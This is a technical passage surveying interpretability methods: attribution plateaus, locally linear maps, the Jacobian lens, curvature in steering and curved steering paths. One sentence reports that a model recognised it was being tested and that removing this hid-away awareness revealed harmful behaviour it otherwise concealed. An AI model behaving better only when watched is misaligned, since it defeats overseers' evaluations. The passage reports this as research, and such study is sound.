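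Derivatives measured in the middle of a plateau give little indication of a large change beyond it. Suppose the output moves from 0 to 1 along the path as 1/(1 + e^(−20(α − ½))), where α is the fraction of the path covered. The slope at the start is 0.0009, so a linear estimate of the change over the whole path is 0.0009, while the actual change is about 1. Averaging slopes along the path gives an accurate estimate if the samples are close enough together. If the jump is ten times as sharp, ten evenly spaced samples give an estimate of 0.002 when the middle of the jump falls halfway between two samples, and 5 when it falls on one.

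Plateaus may therefore explain some of attribution patching's errors, but probably not all. Janiak and colleagues saw similar behaviour in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but named Gemma as an exception. Gemma-2 models nevertheless have some of the largest errors in Zhang and Wang's comparison.

*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) examines how plateaus depend on direction. It rotates an activation towards a chosen direction while keeping its length fixed, and records the smallest angle at which the response passes a threshold. This angle varied with the direction. The paper proposes that a model suppresses small disturbances, which are probably noise, but responds to those along directions that represent features. A Hessian or a pullback metric can't fully express such a preference. If two perpendicular feature directions are eigenvectors with the same eigenvalue,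 every mixture of them has that eigenvalue too, so the eigenvalues can't distinguish the features from the mixtures.

Picozzi found that local measurements are accurate for small steps. This is consistent with plateaus, since a plateau only requires small changes to have small effects.

### A linear map that is exact at one input

*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) appears to offer a much stronger result. For a given prompt, Golden calculates one matrix per input token. Multiplying each matrix by its token's embedding and adding up the results reproduces the model's final output vector with a relative error of about one in a million. He did this for six model families, including Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.

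Most of a transformer's nonlinear steps multiply a vector by a factor. Attention multiplies the tokens' values by attention weights, normalisation divides by a measure of size, and gated MLPs multiply one function of the input by another. Golden computes these factors for the given prompt, holds them constant and differentiates only what remains, which is linear. The resulting matrices are therefore not the Jacobian.

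A network that computes x₁x₂ shows the effect of holding one factor constant. At (1, 2), holding x₂ constant gives the linear map 2x₁, and holding x₁ constant gives the map x₂. Both return the correct output, 2. The true gradient is (2, 1), and its dot product with the input is 4, twice the output. If x₁ then rises to 2, the correct output is 4. The first map returns 4, but the second still returns 2. Both maps are exact at the original input, but whether they predict a change correctly depends on which factor the analyst held constant.

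It is also easy to find a matrix that reproduces a network's output exactly at one input, since yxᵀ/‖x‖² maps any nonzero input x to any output y. Golden states that his matrices hold only at the prompt for which he calculated them, not at nearby inputs, so the word "locally" in his paper's title should be read with care. By contrast, in a ReLU network without biases, the Jacobian at an input reproduces the output throughout the linear piece containing that input.

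The matrices could still be informative, because they come from the model's weights and attention. They had very low rank, and for "The bridge out of Marin is the", their leading directions corresponded to likely next words such as "most" and to input words such as "bridge". The matrices describe how the model assembled one output from its inputs, given its attention pattern, but they don't explain why the model attended where it did or what it would do if a word changed.

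### Slopes averaged over many prompts

Slopes can also be averaged over prompts instead of along a path. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a method called the Jacobian lens, which researchers applied to Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The method averages the Jacobian of the final residual stream with respect to the residual stream at an earlier layer over token positions and 1,000 prompts. Multiplying an activation by this average and then by the model's output matrix gives a score for every word in the vocabulary. The high-scoring words are those that the activation, on average, makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. Each word corresponds to a direction in the residual stream, and the paper calls the set of combinations of a few such directions the J-space.

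The Jacobian is averaged over prompts because on any one prompt it mixes a general tendency to produce a word with how the model uses the activation in that prompt. The average discards the second part, so it doesn't predict what a change would do in a particular context. In one example, words such as "halfway" and "done" scored highly at intermediate layers while the model counted to five, although they appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lists of high-scoring words were mostly uninterpretable.

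Interventions provide evidence that these directions matter. With the J-space suppressed, the model could still write fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. Some of the directions represented the model's recognition that it was being tested, and removing them sometimes revealed harmful behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown. Derivatives suggested where to intervene, and the size of the effect was measured by intervening.

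### Curvature in steering

Activation steering usually changes a model's activations enough for curvature to matter. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) computes the Hessian of a behavioural loss with respect to the steering vector. Removing the components along the directions of highest curvature lowered the vector's curvature by a median factor of 4 and at most 12, while the new vector kept a cosine similarity of more than 0.97 with the original.

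Steering along the high-curvature directions alone moved behaviour the wrong way in 53% to 100% of cases, depending on the condition. The lower figure is close to chance, and the sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, so these results fit erratic behaviour better than a consistent reversal. A jailbreaking experiment supports this interpretation, since steering along those directions disrupted control with either sign. The Hessian helped identify directions to avoid, which is an easier task than predicting the effect of a step.

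### Steering along curved paths

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tried changing the path instead of the vector. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and averaged the layer 28 activations for each answer. The seven averages formed a loop in the order of the week. The researchers fitted one smooth curve through these averages and another through the model's output probabilities, which also formed a loop because the model gives most of the remaining probability to neighbouring days.

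They then compared distances between answers on the two curves with the straight-line distances between activations.

| Task | Correlation of output distance with distance along the activation curve | Correlation of output distance with straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

To test whether the shape affects behaviour, researchers replaced the activation with 50 successive points between two answers, along either the curve or a straight line. Along the curve, the most likely answer moved through the days in order. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, and near the midpoint unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day.

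Other studies found similar problems with straight paths. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), a language model's predictions followed a normal distribution of numbers, and the researchers steered the mean from 300 towards 700. When the mean reached 500, the distribution had become much too wide along the straight path but had kept its shape along the curved one. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, a post by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a model that predicts images of a car on a hill. Straight paths between two positions of the car crossed regions where the predicted image was garbled.

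In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) treat straight and curved steering paths as shortest paths under different measures of distance. The shortest path is a straight line if distance is measured the same way throughout activation space. It bends if the measure makes distances longer outside the region where real activations lie. Their method learns this region without labels for the answers.

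These results show that the activations lie on a curve, which does not imply that the function is curved. Suppose that the seven days sit evenly around a circle of radius 1 and that each day's logit is 10 times the dot product of the activation with that day's position. Every logit is then linear in the activation, so its Hessian is zero everywhere. Tuesday and Wednesday together have a probability of 99.9% halfway from Monday to Thursday around the circle, but 79% halfway along the straight line, which passes close to the centre, where all the logits are small. Tuesday or Wednesday is the most likely answer for two-thirds of the curved path but only 29% of the straight one, so the model seems to skip them on the straight path.

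A function can also be curved when its inputs fill a flat plane, as x₁x₂ is at every point. So finding that the data lie on a curve doesn't show how nonlinear the layers after layer 28 are, and a Hessian measured at one weekday doesn't show that the other six lie on a loop. Recording the logits along the straight path would help distinguish curvature in the data from curvature in the function. If the logits change at a constant rate, the later layers are linear along that path and the strange outputs come from leaving the curve. If they change abruptly, the function is curved there as well.
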